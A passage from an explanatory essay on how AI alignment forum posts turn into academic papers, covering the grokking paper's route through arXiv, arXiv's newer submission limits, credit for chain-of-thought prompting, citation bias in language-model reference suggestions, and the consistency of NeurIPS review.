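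Forum writers may reinvent academic ideas more often than these cases suggest. Bloggers don't have to survey earlier work before posting, and no reviewer will ask them to. Commenters who know the earlier work sometimes supply the missing reference. The five cases all led to papers whose authors had reasons to look for forerunners. When an ordinary post repeats an old result under a new name, nobody may ever recognize it.

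These cases are also subject to survivorship bias. People remember "Goodhart Taxonomy" and the logit lens because researchers kept using them, so they don't show that a typical post leads to research. Even if 100 of the 2,138 posts that Kirchner and colleagues collected had led to papers, that would be under 5%. No one appears to have followed a random sample of posts to find the real figure, or checked how many of the most popular posts led to nothing.

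Even successful posts contain ideas that spread no further. nostalgebraist speculated that the logit lens pointed to a fundamentally better way of generating text from GPT models and left the details for later posts, but other researchers took up the lens itself rather than this idea. The term "optimization daemons" lasted longer, but then the people who knew the idea best set out to replace it.

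## What is lost between a post and a reviewed paper?

A post that becomes a reviewed paper tends to gain tests, context and precision, and to lose speculation, frank statements of how confident the author is, and the discussion in the comments. The best-documented example is a 2022 forum post about a tiny neural network that learned to add. arXiv rejected it twice, and a leading conference accepted a reworked version a few months later. This case may not be typical, since nobody seems to have compared a large sample of posts with the papers that grew out of them.

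### A post about grokking

In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones, then much later suddenly starts getting the new ones right. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (August 2022), Nanda and Lieberum worked out what one such network had learned.

The network was trained to add modulo 113, which is like adding on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Its training data was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all of those correctly, but it needed around 10,000 passes through them before it did well on the rest.

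Neel Nanda found that the network places numbers on circles and adds them by rotating. To add a and b, it gives every possible answer c a score that is roughly:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The sum runs over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 20, the right answer is c = 7, so a + b − c = 113 and every cosine is 1. If the five waves have equal weight, the score is 5. For c = 8, most of the cosines are negative, and the score is about −2.

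A post with a precise, testable result like this should be one of the easier kinds to turn into a paper.

### Rejected twice

Nanda wrote in comments on LessWrong that he printed the post to a PDF and submitted it to arXiv, which rejected it. Other forum members blamed the formatting, and one reported that Thomas Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, apparently thought well of the content. Nanda said he then paid someone about $200 to convert the post to LaTeX, the typesetting system that most machine learning papers use, but arXiv rejected that version too, without explanation.

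Steven Byrnes had a similar experience with *Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, a series of posts that he hired someone to turn into a PDF. arXiv rejected it for reasons he could only guess at, possibly its single-column layout, casual tone, funny pictures or unusual combination of subjects. He then put it on OSF, a repository with looser rules.

These are the authors' own accounts, and people have more reason to comment when arXiv rejects their work than when it accepts it. Another forum member, with 28 papers on arXiv, had never had a problem or delay.

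The second rejection suggests that Nanda faced an obstacle besides formatting. One commenter claimed that arXiv's moderators especially dislike independent researchers without a doctorate. David Manheim, who co-wrote the paper on Goodhart's law, replied that he had no trouble posting papers there without an affiliation.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues submitted the reworked version, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), to arXiv on 12 January 2023, five months after the post, and this time arXiv accepted it. It had new experiments, a more academic structure and three more authors, including Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley. Because all of this changed after the rejection, nobody outside arXiv can tell why it accepted this version. The conference ICLR selected the paper for an oral presentation and labeled it a "top 25% paper."

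### What conversion costs

The best record of the work of turning a post into a paper is for a different post, Issa Rice's explanation of why people work on agent foundations, the theory of how idealized agents reason. Rice estimated that writing the post took less than 20 hours, not counting the reading and thinking, most of which happened during a larger project. Rice logged 89 hours turning it into a paper.

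Manheim, the coauthor, estimated that he spent another 20 to 60 hours. That brings the total to 109 to 149 hours, with Manheim's figure of "closer to 150" at the top of the range. The conversion took at least five times as long as writing the post.

Much of this time went into extra writing, figures and citations, which Manheim considered valuable additions. He saw no such value in the more scholarly style or in the struggle with LaTeX margins and diagrams. Neither author recorded how the hours divided between the useful work and the rest, so it is unclear how much time a simpler format would save.

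The Goodhart paper took similar effort. Manheim estimated that he, Scott Garrabrant and their helpers spent about 100 hours extending the post, drawing diagrams and polishing the text. Another project had already taken more than 1,000 hours, and converting it into a paper cost a couple of thousand dollars and probably took a few dozen more hours. Skipping LaTeX and using screenshots for the diagrams saved time.

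Some researchers think these burdens are useful. Dan Hendrycks, who favors putting the forum's best work on arXiv, suggested that a post that took less than 300 hours to create probably doesn't belong there. He feared that a stream of weaker submissions would annoy arXiv's moderators.

All these estimates come from people who finished converting a post into a paper. The larger loss may be the posts whose authors never started because of the work involved, but nobody has counted those.

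Formatting a post as a paper has probably become easier since 2022, because a language model can now turn a post into LaTeX in minutes. This has also made formatting a poorer sign of quality. Singh (2025) observes in *On arXiv, an Influx of AI Slop Pits Surface Against Substance* that scholarly presentation no longer means what it used to. arXiv has responded with stricter rules.

### arXiv's newer limits

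Many posts don't fit arXiv's rules. Under its *Policies for specific content types*, arXiv normally refuses work such as opinion pieces, proposals for future research and very short pieces. It accepts short comments on other people's work, but with rare exceptions that work must also be on arXiv. In those exceptions, the author must identify the original by its DOI, which most forum posts lack. arXiv would therefore usually refuse even a good, brief rebuttal of a forum post.

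On 31 October 2025, arXiv tightened its practice for computer science. It now considers review articles and position papers (which argue for a view) only after they have passed peer review at a journal or conference (*Attention Authors*, 2025). In explanations quoted by 404 Media, arXiv said that language models had made such papers "fast and easy to write," that hundreds of review articles were arriving every month, and that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies."

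arXiv described this as stricter enforcement of an existing policy, since moderators had always accepted such papers at their own discretion. Ordinary research papers are exempt, including those on the social effects of technology, as The Decoder notes.

The rule matters for alignment because many influential posts are arguments without experiments. Their authors could once submit them to arXiv before seeking peer review. Now, if a moderator classes such a post as a position paper, it must pass peer review first. The boundary between research and position papers is unclear, however. The Goodhart paper has equations and a classification but no experiments, so a moderator today might call it either.

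A year later, arXiv also limited how often people can submit. Since 1 October 2026, each submitter may send two new papers per calendar month and have three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. The numbers explain the urgency:

| Month | Submissions |
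|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers. Dietterich, who now chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors were sending many low-quality papers and that good papers could wait "days or weeks as a result" (quoted in Gault, 2026).

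The limit has not reduced total submissions so far. arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One reason may be that coauthors can take turns submitting. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out.

Few bloggers write more than two papers' worth of research a month, so the limit should seldom stop them directly. But rejected submissions also count toward it, according to Avasthi (2026), who criticizes the policy for tying the pace of science to volunteers' available time. If Nanda had made his two attempts in the same month under this rule, he would have had no submissions left for that month.

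The limit also rules out a plan that forum members discussed in 2022. They wanted to pay one person to contact authors, convert their best posts and publish them on arXiv. A single account could now submit at most 24 papers a year.

### What conferences expect authors to know

At a conference, a post can matter as a source that a paper should have cited or as earlier work that makes the paper less new. NeurIPS's requirement to cite influential papers does not mention posts. ICLR's 2025 reviewer guide was more lenient. Authors did not have to compare their work with papers published in roughly the previous four months. They could also be excused for not knowing about preprints and other work, presumably including posts, that had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference.

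This rule excuses only authors who had not seen a post. Reviewers can seldom tell whether an author had seen it, so those who used a post without citing it have little reason to worry.

Some conferences also tell authors to cite reviewed versions. *Please follow the rules for ARR ACL papers* (2026), a post on Ehud Reiter's blog, quotes the guidelines of the computer vision conference CVPR, under which authors should check whether a preprint has since passed peer review and, if so, cite the reviewed version. The post defends the rule on the good grounds that reviewers often require improvements. But the rule also leads readers away from anything the authors cut to satisfy reviewers.

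### Why authors might not cite their own posts

Anonymous review gives authors a reason not to cite their own earlier posts. They can't write "as we showed in our post" without revealing who they are. Even if they cite the post as if someone else had written it, a reviewer who follows the link will find the same result under their names.

A reviewer who does not guess that the post and the paper share an author could find the paper less original if the post already contains its main finding. ICLR asks reviewers to judge whether a submission will "contribute new knowledge." Leaving the post out avoids both this risk and the risk of revealing who wrote the paper. The authors can add the citation after acceptance, when their names go back on the paper, but they may forget.

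This argument is about incentives, and nobody seems to have measured how often authors act on them. The grokking case fits it only loosely. Nanda and colleagues' final reference list includes two personal blog posts but not the forum post that their paper grew out of. Anonymity could explain why a submission left the post out, but not why the published version, which names the authors, did too. They may have thought of the post as an early draft. Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, cite the Conjecture post on sparse autoencoders even though Lee Sharkey co-wrote both the post and their paper.

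### What changed between the post and the paper

The paper's statement of contributions shows much of what the grokking work gained. Lawrence Chan, who was not an author of the post, tested whether the findings held for networks with other random starting points, designs and prime numbers. He also added a new measure of how far the network had concentrated on a few frequencies. Jess Smith ran further experiments, and Steinhardt suggested organizing the paper around progress measures, quantities that change gradually while a network's test results still look flat.

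One of these tests made the post's central claim more precise. A heading in the post summarized its explanation as "Grokking = Phase Changes + Regularisation + Limited Data." Regularization is any pressure during training toward simpler solutions, and the post had used one kind, weight decay, which shrinks the network's internal numbers. The paper tested two others. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, produced grokking in all three runs at two of its settings, but an L1 penalty, which pushes many of the numbers to exactly zero, never produced it. The type of regularization therefore matters, which the post's formula did not show.

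The paper also has a related work section, which connects the findings to research by Boaz Barak and others, who had introduced the idea of progress measures, and to competing explanations of grokking. One of these explanations attributes grokking to sudden instabilities during training, called slingshots, but the paper reports that many of its networks grokked without slingshots.

According to an appendix, less weight decay makes grokking slower, but the average times given there show the opposite, rising from about 3,000 passes with the least decay to 20,000 with the most.

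The main loss was speculation about why grokking happens. Nanda and Lieberum's post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, devotes long sections to it, and the paper moves a version of these to an appendix. In a later review under the post, Nanda wrote that peer review had made the writing, ideas and experiments "much better and clearer," and he gave Chan most of the credit for the improvements. He also found academic conventions tedious and regretted that some of the more interesting speculation had ended up in the appendix.

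The post's boldest prediction is missing even from the paper's appendix on speculation. Nanda and Lieberum suggested that large models also learn in sudden jumps, one for each small skill, and that the overall learning curve looks smooth only because it adds up many of them. This could be the post's most useful idea for studying larger systems.

The paper is also less specific about how confident its authors were. Several of the post's main sections open with an "epistemic status," a forum custom of stating how much the writer trusts what follows. Nanda was "pretty confident" that he had fully worked out the network's method and less sure how it developed during training, and he warned that the explanation of grokking "could easily be totally wrong." The paper's appendix describes its evidence as "only suggestive," which is fair but gives one level of confidence for the whole discussion.

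A reviewed paper leaves out the comments on the post. In one comment, a reader called dsj argued that sudden jumps were an artifact of AdamW, the training procedure Nanda had used. In January 2023, dsj withdrew the argument, identified the false assumption behind it and described a 101-parameter experiment that contradicted it. This would save time for anyone who had the same idea, but a conference paper has no natural place for it.

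Failed attempts are harder to assess. The Conjecture researchers published inconclusive results on a real language model, which would have been difficult to get into a conference. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) describes a researcher who found that a new optimizer had beaten only a badly tuned baseline. He said the field would not value a publication about it, and he never documented the finding outside Twitter. These examples show that such results can stay in informal posts, but they don't show how many do.

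The table separates what these sources document from what people have only argued.

| What changes | Best evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Speculation moves or disappears | Both grokking texts and Nanda's review | Documented in one case |
| Statements of confidence become less specific | Both grokking texts | Documented in one case |
| Comment threads disappear | The withdrawn argument about AdamW | Documented in one case, likely in most |
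| Failed attempts stay unpublished | A few anecdotes | Mostly argued |
| Arguments without experiments get stuck | arXiv's 2025 rule | The rule is documented, its effect on posts is not |
| Tests and precision improve | The contribution statement and the dropout results | Documented in one case |
| Related work improves | The added section and Manheim's view of the added citations | Documented in two cases |

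Nanda's account deserves some caution because he was judging his own work, though he had reasons for bias in both directions, since the paper helped his career and the process irritated him. He credited academic publication with less than half of the project's benefit in attracting people to the field, and thought that going viral on Twitter had mattered much more.

### Formats between a post and a paper

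Several formats are meant to combine the freedom of a post with some of the checking that a paper gets. Distill, a peer-reviewed online journal launched in 2017, published articles with interactive figures and gave each one a DOI. In their work on grokking, Nanda and colleagues describe their method as "heavily inspired" by a series in Distill and by two later articles on an Anthropic website. But Distill depended on a small group of volunteer editors, who announced a hiatus in 2021.

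Schaeffer and colleagues consider Distill less visible than the main conferences, noting that a critique published there has only 2% as many citations as the paper it criticized. This is weak evidence, because critiques of famous papers probably get far fewer citations than their targets wherever they appear. A fairer test would compare the critique's citation count with those of critiques in conference proceedings.

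ICLR has had a track for reviewed blog posts since 2022. Its first call asked for posts about work the conference had already published. These posts are useful for explaining and criticizing papers, but they move ideas from papers into blogs, so a blogger with an original idea would have needed another way to get it reviewed.

Position paper tracks are a closer fit for conceptual posts. *Computer Science Venues Should Publish Position Papers* (2023) called for them, arguing that researchers' opinions were reaching only people on social media or at small workshops. ICML started one in 2024 and NeurIPS in 2025. These tracks became more important when arXiv changed its rule, because acceptance gives an author the proof of peer review that arXiv now requires. But a position paper may wait months for a decision, whereas a post is public the same day.

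The track that Schaeffer and colleagues propose would also suit posts that point out mistakes in published papers, another common kind. Conferences generally have no way to attach a correction to a paper after accepting it. A post can include corrections, as with dsj's comment, but readers have to find them.

The planned Alignment Journal could publish work that is too theoretical for the main conferences and too long for their page limits. If arXiv recognized the journal's reviews, it might also accept arguments that it now rejects, once the journal had accepted them. However, arXiv reserves the right to decline even work that a journal has accepted.

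Authors can prevent some of the loss without a new venue by citing the original post in the paper. The grokking post now begins with a note that directs readers to the paper. The paper links to a page of Nanda's with code and interactive figures, but a reference to the post would have led readers directly to the missing prediction, the statements of confidence and the comments.

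## Who loses credit when posts go uncited?

Independent and pseudonymous authors probably lose the most, because they have few other ways to show what they contributed. But a missing citation doesn't prove that anyone took their idea. In a well-known dispute over chain-of-thought prompting, video game players used the method about 18 months before Google researchers released a paper on it, but nothing in the paper shows that the researchers had heard of the players.

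### A trick from a text adventure

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In the Google paper's example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys six more. A model that answers immediately gives 27. If the prompt includes a worked solution to a similar problem, the model first writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, then answers 9. The steps help because a model produces one token at a time and can use the tokens it has already written.

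AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model continues the story a player types. In July 2020, some players were using a version that ran on GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model, and comparing results on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A reading list on Gwern Branwen's website, the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, has three entries for 4chan posts from that year. One describes how players discovered the inner monologue effect by talking to a character called Holo, a wise wolf. Another includes a screenshot of a character working through arithmetic.

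The list also includes two tweets posted by a user called kleptid on 17 July 2020, and Zach Robertson's 2020 LessWrong post "You Can Probably Amplify GPT-3 Directly." Another user, blixt, reported in 2020 that it helped to have GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses. Some of these people may have learned the trick from each other, and others may have found it independently.

Later accounts disagree about the dates. Virtual Uncle's *4chan Figured Out AI Reasoning Two Years Before Google’s Research Team Did* puts Robertson's post in mid-2021. Nolan's *4chan Users Discovered Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google Did* dates the players' discovery to 2022 and the Google paper to January 2024. The first version of the paper is dated 28 January 2022, two years earlier than Nolan says. The directory's entries contradict both accounts' dates for the posts.

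In April 2026, The Atlantic published Alex Reisner's article "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'." Reisner sums up the article on his website by saying that the industry "is just copying a trick" that 4chan gamers invented in 2020. The dates fit the claim that the gamers were early, but the claim of copying also needs evidence that the idea passed from them to the companies.

### What the Google paper added

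In *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested the method on math, common sense and simple puzzles with symbols. For the math problems, they wrote eight worked examples by hand and used the same eight on six datasets. They tested five Google models with 422 million to 137 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

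"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" reports that the method helped only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. AI Dungeon players who used only one large model could not have found this.

The researchers also tested why the method works. The table shows the share of math word problems that the largest model solved in two datasets.

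| What the model wrote | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 7.6% | 6.3% |
| Reasoning, then the answer | 45.0% | 14.8% |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| The answer, then reasoning | 7.6% | 5.9% |

The dots gave the model extra tokens to compute with but no way to write out steps, and they made almost no difference. Reasoning after the answer didn't help either, so the gain did not come merely from making relevant knowledge easier for the model to access. The method also worked with examples by three different writers, which makes it less likely that the first set was a lucky choice.

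The final version, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (January 2023), added more models. The largest, Google's PaLM, set a new record on GSM8K with just eight examples. On the easiest problems, which take a single step, the method barely helped or made results worse.

The players and Robertson therefore have a good claim to finding the basic trick earlier, and Wei and colleagues to showing when it works and ruling out some explanations. A fair account would credit both, but most readers see only Wei and colleagues credited. For example, *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey from late 2022, describes the method as "proposed by Wei et al."

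### Did the researchers know about the posts?

The first version calls the work "the first to use a prompting-based approach" to show that reasoning can be drawn out of a large, off-the-shelf language model. The final version drops this claim and rewrites the discussion of related work. Neither version thanks 4chan, kleptid or Robertson, and none of them appears in the final reference list.

Virtual Uncle says that Google softened the claim after people pushed back with dated forum records, but offers no evidence that this was the reason. Conference reviewers could have objected, or the authors could have noticed earlier work by colleagues. In late 2021, Maxwell Nye and others, mostly at Google, had described "scratchpads," where a model writes intermediate calculations. According to *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they tried this both with further training and with a few examples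 in the prompt. If so, the claim to be first was already doubtful, even without the forum posts.

The scratchpad paper is also a better-documented source for the idea. Wei and colleagues cite it as one of the two works closest to theirs. Maarten Bosma co-wrote both papers. In the final version of their paper, Wei and colleagues also thank four other scratchpad authors, Jacob Austin, Henryk Michalewski, Aitor Lewkowycz and Charles Sutton, for discussions. The Google team could easily have developed the method from this work without reading 4chan. It is unknown whether anyone on the scratchpad team had seen the earlier posts.

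Both versions cite one possible link to the forums, a 2021 paper on prompting by Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell, who later co-wrote the *Nature* paper on role play. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists their paper among the early works on the technique. In the main text, however, Wei and colleagues cite it only for the point that results can depend heavily on the prompt. The citation shows that they knew of a paper that could have led them to the posts, but not that they went on to read them.

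Asking for intermediate steps is also an obvious thing to try on math problems, since teachers ask students to show their work. The case therefore stays near the bottom of the scale of evidence for influence, because the only evidence is an earlier date and a general similarity.

The authors could still have added a sentence about the 2020 posts if someone had told them. They did make other corrections, and the final version thanks Sid Maxwell for reporting a mistake in their manual check of the model's errors.

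### Credit for longer context windows

The posters who worked on longer context windows did better. Three papers acknowledged them within months, though in different ways.

| Poster | Later paper | Credit in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan players, kleptid and Robertson | Chain-of-thought paper by Wei and colleagues | None |
| kaiokendev | Position Interpolation, from Meta | An entry in the reference list and a statement that the blogger had the same idea |
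| bloc97 | *Code Llama*, from Meta | A footnote |
| bloc97 and emozilla | *YaRN* | References to the Reddit posts, and apparently authorship |

Meta's Position Interpolation paper is a useful model for anyone who worries that citing an earlier post means admitting to copying it.

*YaRN*'s authors appear to include bloc97 and emozilla, who had posted about the method, so citations of the paper also credit them. A reference or footnote in the paper could not have given bloc97 that credit. When EleutherAI's blog post tells readers to cite *YaRN*, that helps bloc97 but not kaiokendev, who is not known to have joined a paper and would usually get credit only when someone cites the post itself.

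What happened after posting may explain these different outcomes better than the quality of the posts does. A poster who turns an idea into a paper, or joins a team that does, can get credit in the usual way, but not everyone can do this. Issa Rice and David Manheim spent at least 109 hours turning one post into a paper, and first-time authors now need an established researcher's endorsement to submit to arXiv.

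### Who has the most to lose?

A citation leads readers to the original work and adds to a count that universities and funders use to judge people. A researcher at a well-known lab can point to a job title, talks and letters from colleagues. An independent blogger who applies for a grant may have little to show except the posts and any citations to them.

The same number of missing citations can also matter more to someone who has few. In the earlier example of the invented blogger Ruth Okell, 80 papers cited her post and 120 used her phrase without citing her. Citations from those 120 papers would have raised her count from 80 to 200, but would have added only 0.6% to the count of somebody with 20,000.

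Junior researchers are in a similar position to Okell, and other people often decide what their team's papers cite. If a senior colleague thinks a reference to Reddit looks unprofessional, a student may not want to argue. A student who contributed to an earlier post can also lose credit if the paper doesn't cite the post and has a different author list. Dan Braun and Beren Millidge would have lost credit this way if the 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders had not cited their post.

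Pseudonymous authors can build a reputation if they keep the same name, as nostalgebraist has with the logit lens. But to use that reputation to get a job, they have to prove that the account is theirs, which may mean giving up their privacy.

The 4chan players are an extreme case because they posted without even a stable pseudonym. No one could add a citation to their career records, and it would be hard to verify the claim of anyone who came forward. An accurate history would still be worth having, but the clearest loss is to people like Robertson, who published under a name others could cite.

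Nobody seems to have measured how often someone misses out on a job or a grant because a paper didn't cite their post, so the idea that this harms individuals is mostly a reasonable inference from how institutions use citation counts.

### Should authors cite every post they know about?

NeurIPS tells authors to cite any paper that influenced their submission, and the reason for the rule applies equally to posts. If authors leave out a source they used, readers get a false picture of where the work came from, whether or not the source was peer-reviewed. Adding a reference takes very little effort.

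There are also serious arguments against always citing posts. Posts can change or vanish, so readers may be unable to check the reference. Many contain mistakes, and a citation in a respected paper can make a weak post look more reliable than it is. No research team can search every forum, personal blog and chat server before it publishes. A strict citation rule could even reward people who post hundreds of vague guesses and later demand credit for the few that turn out well.

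These arguments are good reasons not to require an endless search, but weak reasons to omit a post that the authors have already read and used. Authors can save a copy of an unstable page and state how much a post established, for instance by writing that Okell "proposed the rule in a blog post and tried it on ten questions." Vague guesses are a smaller problem than they seem, because a guess that didn't help the authors didn't influence them.

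What a team owes Okell depends on what it knew and when:

- If the team took the rule from her post, it should cite her where it introduces the rule.
- If it had the idea first and read her post before publishing, it should cite her and explain the order of events.
- If someone points out the post after publication, the team has done nothing wrong, but it should add a reference to the next version.
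- If it never hears of the post, it has no fault to correct.

A team that only reports its results can reasonably limit its search to the published literature, but a team that claims to be first should also look where others are likely to have done the same thing. By 2022, GPT-3 users had been trading prompts on Twitter, Reddit and LessWrong for more than a year. The first version of the chain-of-thought paper needed either a search of such places or a narrower claim, such as being the first systematic test. A later version dropped the claim, which made the paper more accurate but gave the earlier users no credit.

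Researchers may occasionally have a good reason not to link to a page. A 4chan thread may contain abuse, and the writer of an obscure post may not want thousands of new readers. In these cases, researchers can describe the source, cite a saved excerpt or ask the writer what form of credit they would like.

### Links, archives and identifiers

A web reference can fail through link rot, where the address stops working, or content drift, where the address still works but the page has changed. Content drift is harder to notice because the reader sees a normal page.

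Even a low rate of link rot adds up. If 5% of the working links to posts failed each year, about 60% (0.95¹⁰) would still work after ten years. If each reference also linked to an archived copy, and the copies failed at the same rate but independently, both links would be dead for only about 16% (0.4 × 0.4) of references. In practice the failures may not be independent, since a blogger who deletes a post can also ask an archive to remove its copy.

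The chain-of-thought dispute shows why dated copies matter. Anyone can check when the Google paper appeared, because arXiv dates and keeps each version. 4chan deletes its old threads, so the evidence for the players' discovery depends on screenshots and other copies people happened to save. A screenshot is easy to fake and may cut off the date or the rest of the conversation. A copy made at the time by an independent archive is much stronger evidence.

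An author who cites a post should save it in a public archive, such as the Wayback Machine, the day they read it. The reference can then include the writer's name or pseudonym, the title, the site, the date of the post, and the original and archived addresses. If the idea comes from a comment, the reference should name the commenter and link directly to the comment, because otherwise the credit goes to whoever wrote the post.

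Posters can do some of this work themselves. Scholarly bloggers can get DOIs through Rogue Scholar, and a forum writer can upload a copy to a repository such as Zenodo, which provides a free DOI and keeps versions separate. If the page moves, the repository can update the address behind the DOI, but the DOI doesn't preserve the text. Preservation depends on the repository or archive that holds the copy.

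A ready-made citation entry at the end of a post also helps, as on Keller Jordan's page about Muon. None of these steps will help if later authors never find the post or decide not to mention it.

### What AI writing tools do to citation

Researchers increasingly use language models to suggest references and draft sentences about earlier work. Authors can also use these models to disguise borrowed ideas, but even honest use could shift credit away from posts, because models tend to recommend works that are already famous. Merton described the human version, the Matthew effect, in which well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work.

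In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2024), Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues gave GPT-4 the abstracts and introductions of 166 machine learning papers, with each citation replaced by a number. They asked the model to suggest a reference for each number. The papers had 3,066 references in total.

About 64% of the suggestions matched a real work in Semantic Scholar. These works had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the references the authors had chosen. A preference for older works, which have had longer to collect citations, did not explain the gap. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 showed the same tendency toward highly cited works.

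GPT-4 had to answer from memory in this test. It could probably recall famous titles more accurately than obscure ones, and the comparison left out any title it got wrong or made up. The bias may therefore be smaller in a tool that looks up its references, but it might not disappear, since a search engine can also rank popular papers first.

Liu, Chen and colleagues reported a more detailed test in *Citing Less Critically* (September 2026). They removed sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language processing and asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, to write a replacement for each sentence and choose the works to cite. The models saw the sentences before and after the gap, the section heading, basic details of the paper and the number of works the authors had cited. Another model then judged whether each sentence supported the cited work, contrasted with it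 or only mentioned it.

The six models chose works with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the works people had chosen for the same kind of sentence. The models also picked older works and wrote fewer critical sentences, with contrasting sentences making up 11% to 17% of their output, compared with 19% of the human sentences. Where a person had written a contrasting sentence, the model's replacement supported the cited work in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases.

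The task may exaggerate this last difference, because the neighboring sentences don't always show that the authors disagreed with someone. To check the judging, the researchers also used three human annotators, who likewise found fewer critical sentences from the models, and a second AI judge, which found even fewer than the first.

In the human-written sentences, works cited for contrast were typically newer than those cited for background and had about half as many citations (322 compared with 670). Liu and colleagues found that the models' preference for popular, older work was strongest in citations made for contrast. A tool with this preference would be likely to miss a recent forum post that criticizes a method.

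However, people often cited authors close to them in a co-author network, especially in supporting sentences, while the models selected more distant ones. A tool that ignores social ties might therefore help a blogger who has never worked with anyone in the field. But the tool would first have to find her work, which is less likely because the models tended to select highly cited work.

Neither study measured what happens to posts. Algaba and colleagues checked suggestions against Semantic Scholar, and Liu and colleagues dropped references they couldn't match in Dimensions, another research index. The first study would probably have counted a correct suggestion of a LessWrong post as nonexistent, and the second would probably have dropped it. Newer models with web search may find posts more often, so a useful next test would be to give them papers known to credit a post and check whether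 they suggest it.

Even with better search, a model that fills in a missing citation in a finished draft has no record of what the author read months earlier, so it looks for a work that fits the sentence. If Okell's post gave a researcher the idea, the model may suggest the workshop paper that tested her rule, and the reference will look appropriate. The researcher can avoid this by keeping a list of posts, comments and conversations during the project and checking the draft against it before adding any suggested references.

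## How well are arguments in posts checked?

Nobody seems to have measured how many errors forum readers catch, so we can't tell whether posts are checked better or worse than papers. In a test of how consistent conference review is, two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, and each rejected about half of those the other accepted. But conferences assign reviewers to every paper, while a post may get many careful comments or none.

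### Who checks a claim, and what record remains?

In 2021, more than 8,000 unpaid reviewers and 708 area chairs handled 9,122 submissions to NeurIPS. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that 99.7% of submissions had at least three reviews when their authors first saw the reviews, about ten weeks after the deadline. Decisions followed eight weeks later. Only the assigned committee members could see a submission during that time.

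LessWrong doesn't assign reviewers to posts. Anyone with an account can comment as soon as a post appears, and commenters normally see the author's name, the votes so far and other people's comments. Votes determine how prominently the site shows a post, but readers can't tell from them whether the voters checked its argument. A reader with a longer objection can write a separate post in reply.

LessWrong also holds an annual review, in which users nominate posts that are at least a year old, write assessments of them and vote on which have held up. Reviewers can use what people have learned since a post appeared, but by then a paper may already have built on the post.

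The comments under a post may understate how much scrutiny it received, because some checking happens in private. Many forum writers circulate drafts privately before posting. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, has said that he gives authors private feedback on their papers, and that publishing it might take ten times as much work because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds.

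| | Forum post | LessWrong's annual review | NeurIPS paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Whoever chooses to read and comment | Users who choose to review and vote | Assigned reviewers and an area chair |
| What they can see | The post, its author's name, the votes and other comments | The same, plus at least a year of later work | The paper without names, then the authors' reply and the other reviews |
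| What happens to an error | The author may correct it, defend it or ignore it | A reviewer may point it out, and voters may rank the post lower | The authors may fix it or the committee may reject the paper, but after acceptance any correction is up to the authors |
| What record remains | The post and its comments, unless someone edits or deletes them | The reviews and the result of the vote | Public reviews if the paper is accepted, but private ones by default if it is not |

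The last row shows one advantage of forums. An objection to a bad post usually stays right below it, where the next reader can find it. When NeurIPS rejects a paper, its authors can submit it to another conference, whose reviewers may never see the original objections.

### How consistent is conference review?

For the 2021 experiment, the conference's organizers picked 10% of submissions at random and assigned each to two separate committees, which did not know about the duplication. The committees disagreed about 203 (23.0%) of the 882 papers that were still under review when the first reviews came out.

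One set of committees accepted 206 papers and the other 195, or about 22.7% each, with only 99 in common. If both had chosen at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or about 35.1%, of the papers. They agreed more than chance would predict, but their judgments were still closer to chance than to perfect agreement. The two sets agreed even less about the best work, picking 29 and 25 papers for special presentations with only three in common.

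The experiment measures consistency, not how well committees catch errors. Two committees can miss the same mistake, or disagree about a paper that has none. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people in charge of the disputed papers what had happened, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline and the committees did not really disagree. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had not.

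The organizers accepted a disputed paper unless one committee had found a fatal flaw, such as a hard-to-fix error in a major result. They rejected four of the 203 disputed papers for this reason, though the other committee had recommended accepting all four. That small share doesn't include papers with fatal flaws that both committees missed.

The first such experiment, in 2014, gave a similar result, with disagreement on 43 of 166 papers. Cortes and Lawrence ran it and later concluded from simulations that the main cause was subjectivity in reviewers' assessments (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). Beygelzimer and colleagues cite Cortes and Lawrence's estimate that subjective opinion accounts for about half of the variation.

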